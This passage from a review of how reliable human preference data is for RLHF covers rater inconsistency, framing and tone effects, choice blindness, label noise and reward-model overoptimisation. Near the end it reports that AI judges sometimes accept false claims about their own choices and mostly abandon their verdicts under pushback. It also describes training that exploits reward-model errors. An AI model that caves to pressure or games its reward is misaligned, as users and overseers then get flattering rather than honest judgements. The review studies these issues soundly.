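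The 320 comparisons may also have been unusually hard. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the reward model predicted the workers' choices several percentage points less accurately on this sample than on the full test set. Anthropic had let the workers use their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful", and had vetted them by the quality of their writing, not their labels. They often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. But the largest reward model, trained to predict the workers' choices, matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the workers' choices did, possibly because much of the workers' error was random and fitting a model to more than 100,000 choices averages a lot of it out. Earlier training on other preference data may also have helped.

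Raters can also agree closely on labels that don't measure what researchers intended. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers wrote rules strict enough to get coders to agree, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. They argue that many teams treat agreement as proof of validity when it is only one sign of reliability, since annotators can all misread an instruction in the same way.

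### Asking the same person twice

When two people disagree, they may want different things, or one of them may have answered carelessly. Asking each of them the same question again helps distinguish these two cases.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested whether people make the same choice when they judge the same pair of chatbot answers twice. Participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, with one answer in each pair drawing on personal information about them. Judging for themselves, rather than guessing what a stranger wanted, should have made their choices more stable. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs, or 68%.

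If each person had a usual favourite in every pair and chose it with a fixed probability, agreeing with themselves 68% of the time would correspond to choosing the favourite 80% of the time (ignoring ties, which the scale allowed). Two people with identical tastes would then also agree with each other on only 68% of pairs. So a good part of the disagreement between raters may come from each rater's own inconsistency, though ten people are too few to estimate how much.

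Participants repeated 74% of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of the 29 they had marked "slightly better". Stronger preferences should be more consistent, but with so few pairs the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless used only the strong preferences to build and test their reward model.

Consistency also depends on the question. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), expert raters judged spoken descriptions of video, which help blind people follow what is on screen. When the Italian and German raters repeated their ratings, their overall quality scores were consistent, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.80. They were also fairly consistent about whether a description was ungrammatical (0.56 to 0.72). On whether it had a "contextual gap", the kappa was 0.04, so their first and second answers agreed barely more often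 than expected by chance.

In another study, annotators disagreed with one another but were each fairly consistent over time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked annotators to rate how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. When annotators rated the same pair again after a delay, with the two answers in reverse order, no one's rating changed by more than one point. Random ratings would stay within one point about half the time. Each annotator probably had a stable idea of what "similar in meaning" meant, but these ideas differed between annotators.

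Averages over many people can be very stable even when individual judgments are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about ad placement in chatbot answers, then repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated the group's preferences from each half. The reliability across halves was about 0.97. Averaging can often give a developer a repeatable answer about which of two versions a crowd prefers, but any bias the crowd shares will appear in both halves.

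### Answers without opinions behind them

Survey researchers met unstable answers long before AI developers did. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on three lines of that research.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse showed that people's answers to the same political questions at different times often barely correlated. He concluded that many people had no opinion on the issue and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey results can change a lot when people can answer "I don't know", an option that raters don't have when they are forced to choose between two chatbot answers.

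Psychologists found a different kind of instability. Paul Slovic and others showed that people often have no ready-made preference to report and build one while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind. The same person may choose A over B and then, when asked to put a number on each, give B the higher one. Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference does contain information, because it shows what the person cares about when their attention is on certain features. But it may not carry over to a situation that draws attention to others. (In choice blindness, an extreme case, people fail to notice that the option presented as their choice is the one they rejected.)

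The third line of research concerns measurement invariance, which means that a question works the same way for everyone who answers it. Invariance fails if raters understand "helpful" differently. Asking each rater the same question twice won't reveal this, so researchers have to interview raters about what they understood or check statistically whether groups that should answer a question alike do so.

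In *Athena* (2024), three people judged what an AI agent had done, and their agreement (average kappa) was 0.76 for safety but 0.44 for helpfulness. The researchers attributed the lower agreement on helpfulness to the lack of a shared definition, but they didn't test that explanation.

Ghafouri and colleagues combine these ideas in a taxonomy of annotators' answers. They applied it to 44 cases in which one person gave clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange with the same AI model.

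| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Example of one person's scores out of 100 | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | "Hello", answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot, depending on what the rater notices | A neutral reply to whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
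| Measurement artefact | A misread task or a careless answer | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, possibly not yet settled | Agreement with a user's political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues would drop non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the question where preferences are constructed, fix the task where there are artefacts, and keep genuine preferences even when people disagree. They see these categories as points on a continuum, and accept that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look identical in the data.

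### How common inconsistency is

The 44 cases come from PRISM, one of two public datasets in which Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold about 8,000 conversations, many about values or controversial subjects, with 21 language models. Participants rated up to four answers at a time with a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, and participants got no guidelines on what made an answer good. Kirk and colleagues acknowledged that a slider makes each person's ratings noisier than a simple ranking would.

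For the other dataset, *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many borderline cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They measured similarity with software that scores how close two texts are in meaning, up to a maximum of 1, and set the threshold at 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where no prompt was repeated. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

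Both percentages include differences that a perfectly consistent person might produce. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical answers; in the others, the person scored two different answers, almost always to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from about 44,000 pairs described in an appendix, which probably include different answers that participants saw side by side and were supposed to score differently.

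The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected a difference in four of those pairs. In one of the four, one prompt concerned gaining the trust of children under 12 and the other concerned gaining the trust of teenagers. The researchers considered the prompts in each of the remaining three pairs to be the same request in different words. On these three pairs, 29% of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. The 29% is a better estimate of the effect of wording alone than the headline 35.7%, although it rests on only three pairs and on one researcher's judgement that the prompts in each pair were equivalent.

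Two of the three pairs also show why it matters whether inconsistency is random. One pair was about how to look for security flaws in an app. About 22% of people changed their score by more than 30 points between the two wordings, but the averages were 48 and 49, so the individual swings cancelled out. The other pair was about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. There, 24% of people made swings of that size, including one who scored the two requests 100 and 0, and the averages were 80 and 65. Recruiting more raters would average out the random swings in the first pair but wouldn't remove the 15-point gap in the second.

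The breakdown into types is weaker evidence than these score differences. The researchers classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content. Their finding that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and other generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the method. PRISM participants also rated answers side by side, so an ordinary greeting might have scored higher next to poor alternatives than next to good ones. That could explain the "Hello" exchange's scores of 50 and 100 better than its score of 10. The 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so they can't show what share of PRISM's 68,371 ratings are non-attitudes.

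### Whether inconsistency changes the result

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They also found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. If both findings hold up, unstable ratings bias the verdicts towards leniency as well as adding noise.

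But in this analysis, "inconsistent" describes how much a person's scores vary among prompts on the same theme. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes and divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. Someone who separates mild cases of child harm from severe ones therefore counts as less consistent than someone who rates them all near 100, though the first person may be the more careful judge. So the link between consistency and strictness may come partly from how consistency was measured.

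The 18.6% is also hard to reconstruct. It comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took their majority verdict, with 50 as the cut-off for harmful. Using only the more consistent half of the raters reversed 17 verdicts, or 11% of the 150 prompts. Using only the less consistent half reversed 11. Adding the two gives 28, or 18.7%, which may be the source of the figure. Dropping half the raters at random would probably also change some verdicts, especially in a dataset built around borderline prompts.

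Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model or language model, and they call it an open question whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve one. They also tested whether a developer could screen out inconsistent raters in advance, but age, education, politics, psychological traits and the other characteristics they tried explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

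### Reward models as judges of the raters

Most preference datasets contain no repeated questions, so some researchers have checked the labels against reward models instead. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight reward models that scored well on a public test to judge the comparisons in HH-RLHF. All eight contradicted the human label in 7% of cases, and between five and seven did so in another 19%. The researchers classed these cases, more than a quarter of the data, as having low or no agreement. All eight models supported the human label in 37%.

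Some of the rejected labels look like plain mistakes. When a user asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, the annotator preferred an answer that suggested talking with the dog to find out what it needs over one that suggested a dog bed and toys. Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 comparisons, with the extra options "both are good" and "both are bad". The more reward models supported an original label, the more often these people did too. Among the comparisons where all eight models and most of the three people rejected the original label, the researchers attributed 64% to clear mislabelling.

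A model can in principle judge better than an individual person. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well chatbots support users' control over their own decisions. OpenAI's o3 model and 468 online workers scored the chatbots' answers. o3's scores agreed with the workers' average with an alpha of 0.58, compared with 0.32 between a single worker and the average of the others. When the researchers reviewed disagreements between o3 and the workers, they tended to side with o3.

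But a reward model can predict the average person's preference well and still be wrong, and a committee of eight reward models can share a bias because developers often train them on similar preference data. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models favoured answers endorsing a user's mistake on about a third of prompts. On such a prompt, the committee could unanimously overrule an annotator who preferred the correct answer.

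Reward models also cannot indicate that both answers are bad. Yeh and colleagues' relabellers often chose that option for comparisons about harmlessness, where the committee was most divided. A committee's unanimous rejection of a label is a good reason to recheck it, but only a person or a checkable fact can show that the label was wrong.

### Disagreement with a cause

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that kept each annotator's individual judgement. In MultiPref, where four people judged each pair of answers, annotators disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, with three to five people per pair, they disagreed on 24%. (These counts leave out pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference.) Kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Yet reward models trained on such data scored the two answers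 about as far apart on divided pairs as on pairs where people agreed. A large gap between a reward model's scores therefore doesn't mean that people would agree with its choice.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the divided pairs to identify possible reasons for the disagreement, and a pair could have several. Response length played a part in about 40%. When one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, one model answered in 356 words and another in 53. The prompt was ambiguous in about a fifth of cases. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a database and the other produced a command prompt. Factual mistakes and other outright errors were a factor in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

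The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not mistakes. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the answers usually differed in ways that could reasonably be a matter of taste. They inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts and didn't have annotators judge the same pairs again. Repeated judgments would have helped distinguish annotators with a real taste for short answers, who would choose the short one each time, from those who didn't care and would switch.

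The idea that disagreement can be informative predates chatbots trained with RLHF. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposed the term "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Kraus and Kroll suggest using the type of task to decide whether differences between annotators are errors. Any difference is an error when annotators are counting how often the name Susan appears in a document. But identifying sexist language requires them to draw on their own experience and beliefs, so a developer who keeps only the majority label discards some of the information the annotators were asked to provide. Kraus and Kroll add that annotators also make ordinary mistakes on subjective tasks, so keeping every label isn't the solution either. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation,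 which it can't.

Both datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues used contain evidence of real differences between people. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as one asking whether God exists, where participants preferred different answers. In their US sample, no model was the favourite of more than 45% of the people who saw its answer beside three others.

Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse rated PluriHarms prompts as more harmful, and that more educated people rated them as less harmful. But together, all the personal traits they measured explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. The content of the prompts explained 27%. The rest could be stable personal views that the traits don't capture, or noise. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so it isn't possible to tell which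 from these data.

### Clear differences and better tasks

People agree more often when one answer is clearly better. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes an earlier project in which researchers compared summaries of online posts. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries by the same trained model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest, between a summary by a weaker model and one written by a person. Corrected for chance, these agreement rates are 0.3 and 0.6. For one pair in the dataset, all 22 voters chose the same summary, but they split 11 to 11 on another pair.

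An agreement rate depends on the pairs of answers being compared as well as on the raters. As models improve and their answers become more alike, agreement may fall even if raters are as careful as before. Disagreement matters less when two answers are nearly equal in quality, but raters may also disagree because one answer contains an error that is hard to spot.

Better task design can raise agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators agreed 62% of the time when asked for one overall preference, but 69% and 67% of the time when asked separately about helpfulness and safety. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds, short sessions, and a small pilot in which researchers check whether the instructions caused each disagreement. In *TaP* (2025), agreement among human annotators on 300 pairs was close to 80%. The summary researchers raised their agreement to about 95% by discussing the comparisons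 with one another. Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also lead people to defer to a confident colleague, so some of that increase may be conformity.

A simpler way to raise agreement is to have several annotators judge each comparison. In the summary project, using the most common choice among three annotators instead of one annotator's choice raised agreement from 72% to 77%.

A developer who avoids the problem by keeping only the comparisons on which everyone agrees may not get the best reward model. Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a spread of agreement levels like that of the full dataset, and one was random. The model trained on the spread was the best at predicting new human choices, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst. They suggest that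 easy comparisons mostly teach a model obvious things, such as avoiding bad grammar, and that it needs some disputed ones to learn about subtler qualities like tone and conciseness.

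## Experiments on how the way of asking changes the answer

Someone may prefer one answer on Monday and another on Thursday for reasons unrelated to how they were asked. To measure the effect of how people are asked, researchers keep the answers the same and change how they ask about them or display them. Other experiments keep an answer's substance the same and change its style.

### Ratings and comparisons

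Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students on a computer science course judge 720 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF in two formats. Each student rated about 80 answers one by one, from 1 to 5, and at another time saw the same answers in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". Two students judged each pair.

Neither ratings nor direct choices produced clearly better agreement between students. Kappa was 0.38 for ratings converted into choices and 0.40 for direct choices. Christiano and colleagues had found that people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring, but their raters watched short clips of simulated robots, and text may be different.

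The two formats often gave different results. The choice implied by a student's ratings matched the student's direct choice on only 60% of pairs. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, but on 12% of pairs the student favoured one answer in the ratings and the other in the direct choice.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also checked whether the same items were ambiguous in both formats, counting an item as ambiguous if two students' scores were at least three points apart. About 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons met this definition, but the two sets of items overlapped by only about a quarter. They conclude that disagreement comes mainly from the format and the choice of annotators, and that very few items are ambiguous regardless of format.

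The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. With two students per item, a wide gap may come from one careless answer, which wouldn't recur in any format. A harsh student and a lenient one can also score an answer three points apart and still agree on which of two answers is better. Nobody did the same task twice, so the experiment didn't measure how inconsistent students are when the format stays the same. The ten ChatGPT users who repeated identical comparisons after three days gave the same answer only 68% of the time. They used a different scale, but the figure suggests that much of the mismatch between formats could have occurred without a change of format.

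*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found an even larger mismatch. The researchers collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct choices for 500 pairs of answers, and the two conflicted on 59.4% of pairs. On 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and on 14.2% they gave opposite winners. The formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs, only a little more than the 33% or so expected by chance given how often each format produced each result (a kappa of about 0.11). But the ratings and choices were collected independently, so some of the mismatch may come from differences between people.

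In one example, annotators who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Annotators who rated each answer separately gave the dull one an average score and marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. Comparing answers may draw attention to their differences, while rating one encourages people to check it against the request.

The format used for testing can also affect which model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both produced by GPT-3.5. They used each for best-of-N sampling, generating 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. People then judged the selected answers against those of a reference model. When they compared answers directly, the language model won 33.9% of the time without selection, 39.2% with the ratings-trained reward model and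 45.1% with the comparison-trained one. When people rated answers instead, the two reward models brought almost the same improvement, 5 and 4.3 percentage points.

### Wording, order and labels

Researchers have also changed the question on purpose to get more useful data. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran an experiment in which only the wording of the question differed between groups. The wording steered people towards one of two theories of how people judge behaviour. One theory assumes that people prefer the clip that earns more reward, and the other that they prefer the clip with the better decisions. The theories can predict different choices, because a driver who starts next to the destination and dawdles may earn more reward than one who starts far away and drives perfectly. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*,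 cites this work as evidence that simple changes of wording or display shift annotators' preferences.

An earlier question can influence the answer to a later one. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of people to give answers an overall quality score straight away. Another group first checked the answers for a list of errors, such as repetition and false statements, before scoring them the same way. The second group's scores were more closely related to almost every type of error. A checklist may help people notice mistakes, but they also learn from it which mistakes are supposed to matter.

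Labels and order also affect what people choose. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), people chose among three research abstracts: one written by a person, one by a language model, and one that a model had edited. They chose the edited version 45% of the time overall, but 55% of the time when they knew who had written what. In two of the experiment's conditions, people chose the first abstract they saw only 22% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance.

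Chatbots often give reasons for their answers. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that AI-written reasons for or against an answer changed how plausible people rated it.

### Length, formatting and confident tone

Hosking and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on tone. They gave several language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and mark any factual errors in the responses. The researchers also checked a sample themselves.

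| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | The researchers found factual errors in |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the answers that actually contained the most errors. Hosking and colleagues also found that answers people described as more assertive got higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. False statements lowered those scores much less than refusals did.

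The tone instructions changed what the answers contained as well as how they sounded. Cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers themselves checked about 60 answers per tone and acknowledge that they weren't strictly unbiased judges. The models date from 2023.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the tone of an AI explanation affects how often people report errors in it. Each of 800 people read one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario. The researchers planted an error in some explanations and varied the tone by changing only words that express certainty, such as "might" or "definitely". People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Their agreement with the AI's judgement and their stated trust in it barely changed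 with tone, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected the effect.

These percentages probably include reports of errors in clean explanations, because they are all lower than the average detection rate of 58% (39% for omissions, 69% for contradictions and 66% for invented details). People also reported errors in 15.5% of the clean explanations. A confident tone may therefore have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections. But Park and colleagues report that the effect was largest for omissions, so fewer false alarms probably don't explain all of it.

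Longer explanations can increase people's confidence without making their judgements more accurate. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the chance that an AI model's answer was right. The models explained their answers at three lengths and three levels of certainty, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". People were more confident when the explanation was longer or expressed more certainty. But after long explanations, they gave a correct answer a higher probability than an incorrect one only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the model stated only how sure it was, the figure was 57%.

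Paying attention to tone is reasonable if the tone carries information. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They mostly lacked the knowledge to check the answers themselves, so they had little besides the wording to judge by.

A more recent experiment suggests that people may also miss errors in long answers from newer models, but the evidence is thin. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 answers from GPT-5 to questions from a critical-thinking test. The researchers had planted a false conclusion in seven of the answers. The estimated chance of catching it was 54% for medium-length answers, 31% for long ones and 25% for short ones. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage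 points or more. Each question also had an answer of only one length, so there were only two or three false answers of each length, and the medium-length ones may just have been easier to spot.

The evidence that people prefer longer answers is mixed. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, but they had capped answers at 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), which left little room for one.

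There is less controlled evidence on formatting. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French public voting site for chatbots, notes that longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, so the effects of length and formatting on votes are hard to separate. It adds that an earlier study of another voting site couldn't determine whether style was a bias or a sign of quality. Bold text, for example, might distract voters from weak content or make a good answer easier to use.

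Preferring a text for its style can be reasonable, for example when it is the clearer of two equally accurate texts. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had polished, mainly because they found them clearer and more exciting. Style does harm when it changes people's judgement of something else, such as whether a statement is true.

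### Choice blindness

Psychologists have also tested whether people notice when someone switches what they chose. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment the researchers first ran in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Sometimes the researchers used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. People noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. In most of the other cases, they explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected.

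Wu adapted this experiment to AI feedback. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After ten of these choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new screen, told them they had chosen it as the better one, and asked why. Four of those ten screens showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and missed or ignored the other 182 (91%).

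Language models sorted the written reasons by which answer they referred to, and Wu checked the results by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That this was not the answer they had selected | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Vague praise that would fit either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

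Only the 42 cases in which people praised specific features of the answer they had rejected clearly resemble the original experiment. For example, one participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet. In another 69 cases, people gave reasons for their real choice, so they had probably remembered it and paid little attention to the new screen. Nine participants didn't object to any swap but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

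The experiment shows that people are poor at monitoring what happens to their choices. Wu takes the result as a challenge to the assumption that annotators' preferences are stable, but the software had recorded each choice before making the swap, and in ordinary annotation that choice would already be in the dataset. An annotator could pick the better answer for good reasons and then fail to read the next screen properly, so missing the swap doesn't mean the choice was wrong or that the annotator would have chosen differently a second time. To test whether preferences are stable, Wu would have had to repeat the comparisons, which the paper lists as future work.

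It is also a small study by a single author. The reported 95% confidence interval, 86% to 94%, was calculated as if the 200 swaps were independent, even though each person saw four. The true uncertainty is probably greater, but the main finding would still hold, since 39 of the 50 participants reported no swaps.

Some people may notice a swap and say nothing because they trust the experimenter. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 77 students choosing between faces on a computer. Partway through, some students saw a fake error message, and an actor playing the researcher fixed it either competently or ineptly. On the next swap, 44% of students who met the inept researcher reported it, compared with 11% of those who met the competent one and 13% of those who saw no error. By the following swap, the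 difference was no longer significant. Marchant and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which detection rose from 33% to 80% when an interviewer helped people recall how they had decided.

### Later preferences and reasons

A false belief about an earlier choice can affect the next one. In a 2013 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked 40 people to choose between pairs of faces, and sometimes gave them the face they had rejected. They then showed them the same pairs again, without swaps. People chose the same face again in 93.3% of cases when there had been no swap. After a swap, they returned to their original choice in only 56.6% of cases, or 43.8% if they hadn't detected it. When they rated every face separately at the end, they also gave higher scores to rejected faces they had received through a swap.

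The 93.3% is good evidence that people can have stable preferences, at least over a short session and for faces. The fall after a swap is good evidence that those preferences can change, because the researchers assigned swaps at random. People who missed the swap may have cared less about the choice to begin with, which may explain part of the fall among them. Johansson and colleagues also describe similar experiments on political attitudes, in which swaps strongly influenced people's voting intentions a week before an election.

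Annotation software doesn't normally swap answers, but software that showed annotators the wrong answer as their preference could influence their later labels as well as corrupt their records.

Asking annotators for reasons is only a partial check on their choices. Wu describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences in quality that didn't exist. According to Marchant and colleagues, people can often report how confident they were or how much effort a decision took, but they have little access to the process that produced the decision. A developer can still learn from a written reason that an annotator misread the task, but can't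 use it to rule out that the length or tone of a response influenced the choice.

### AI judges under the same test

Wu also tested fifteen language models as judges, using 200 pairs from HH-RLHF. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, Wu calmly told the model that it had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33% of the time. The models could detect the false claim by checking their original choice, which was still in the conversation. Wu's human participants had no such record on screen.

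When Wu asked the models to give only their choice at first, without reasons, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models remained almost perfect.

Open disagreement had a much stronger effect. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but said that the other answer was much better and asked it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. This figure covers thirteen models because a coding error spoiled the test for two others. A judge that changes its verdict this easily adds little independent information, although giving in isn't always wrong, since many HH-RLHF pairs are close and a person's opinion could be a reason to reconsider. Many of the models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer judges may behave differently.

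### Reward models trained on wrong labels

In a third experiment, Wu measured how much damage wrong labels do. Wu randomly reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, then trained two kinds of reward model on them, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion).

Pairwise accuracy, which is how often a reward model prefers the same answer as the annotator, fell slowly as more labels were reversed. For the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed, which still left it above 61%. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving at about 16% reversed labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. A developer who looked only at accuracy could therefore miss a good deal of label corruption.

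But a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a worse reward model. Random errors, like those of the careless annotators in the earlier example, shrink score gaps but don't change the order of the answers. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order, and developers can rescale the scores for other kinds of training. It is more worrying that the smaller model trained on 30% reversed labels disagreed with the model trained on the original labels on 20% of test pairs.

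Wu then used the smaller reward models to choose among up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The model trained on the original labels was the standard of quality, although those labels contain errors too. The benefit of choosing shrank as corruption increased, and disappeared at 50%, where labels carry no information. Wu warns that even at 50%, the scores of the chosen answers rose as the number of candidates grew. Random scores would rise in the same way, because adding candidates can't lower the highest score, so a reward model's own scores can't be used to check its quality.

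The scores from the model trained with half its labels reversed weren't entirely random, because they had a rank correlation of 0.39 with answer length. A reward model giving higher scores to long answers therefore doesn't prove that its annotators preferred them.

The effect of label errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu again reversed 30% of labels, choosing either the pairs with the widest score gaps or those with the narrowest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both kinds of model, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. Wu argues that unstable preferences are therefore especially harmful, because people are least sure about close pairs. But annotators who can't decide between two answers would choose at random and get about half of such pairs wrong. Wu reversed all the close pairs chosen, which is closer to what would happen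 if annotators shared a bias that decided every close case.

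## Experiments in which models are trained on approval

A flaw in a reward model may do little harm when the reward model only predicts people's choices. The flaw matters more in training, which searches for the highest-scoring answers, including those the reward model overrates. Several groups have trained models on approval under controlled conditions to see what the models learn.

### When the score and the quality diverge

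Measuring overoptimisation requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and having people judge them all would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores.

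At first, both scores rose. With more optimisation, the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

R is the improvement over the starting model. The distance from that model, d, is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast overoptimisation cancels the improvement. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, quality would peak at a distance of 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers per prompt. The formula for reinforcement learning is similar, with β log d in place of βd. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000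 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The gold model was consistent and, by definition, unbiased, so overoptimisation doesn't require bad raters. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and can incorrectly score answers unlike those it was trained on.

Simple random error can't fully explain the fall either. Suppose a score is true quality plus an independent random error, and quality and error follow bell curves of the same width. Choosing answers with higher scores would then still raise quality, by half as much as it raises the scores. Since quality eventually went down, Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must have had a different distribution or a more systematic cause.

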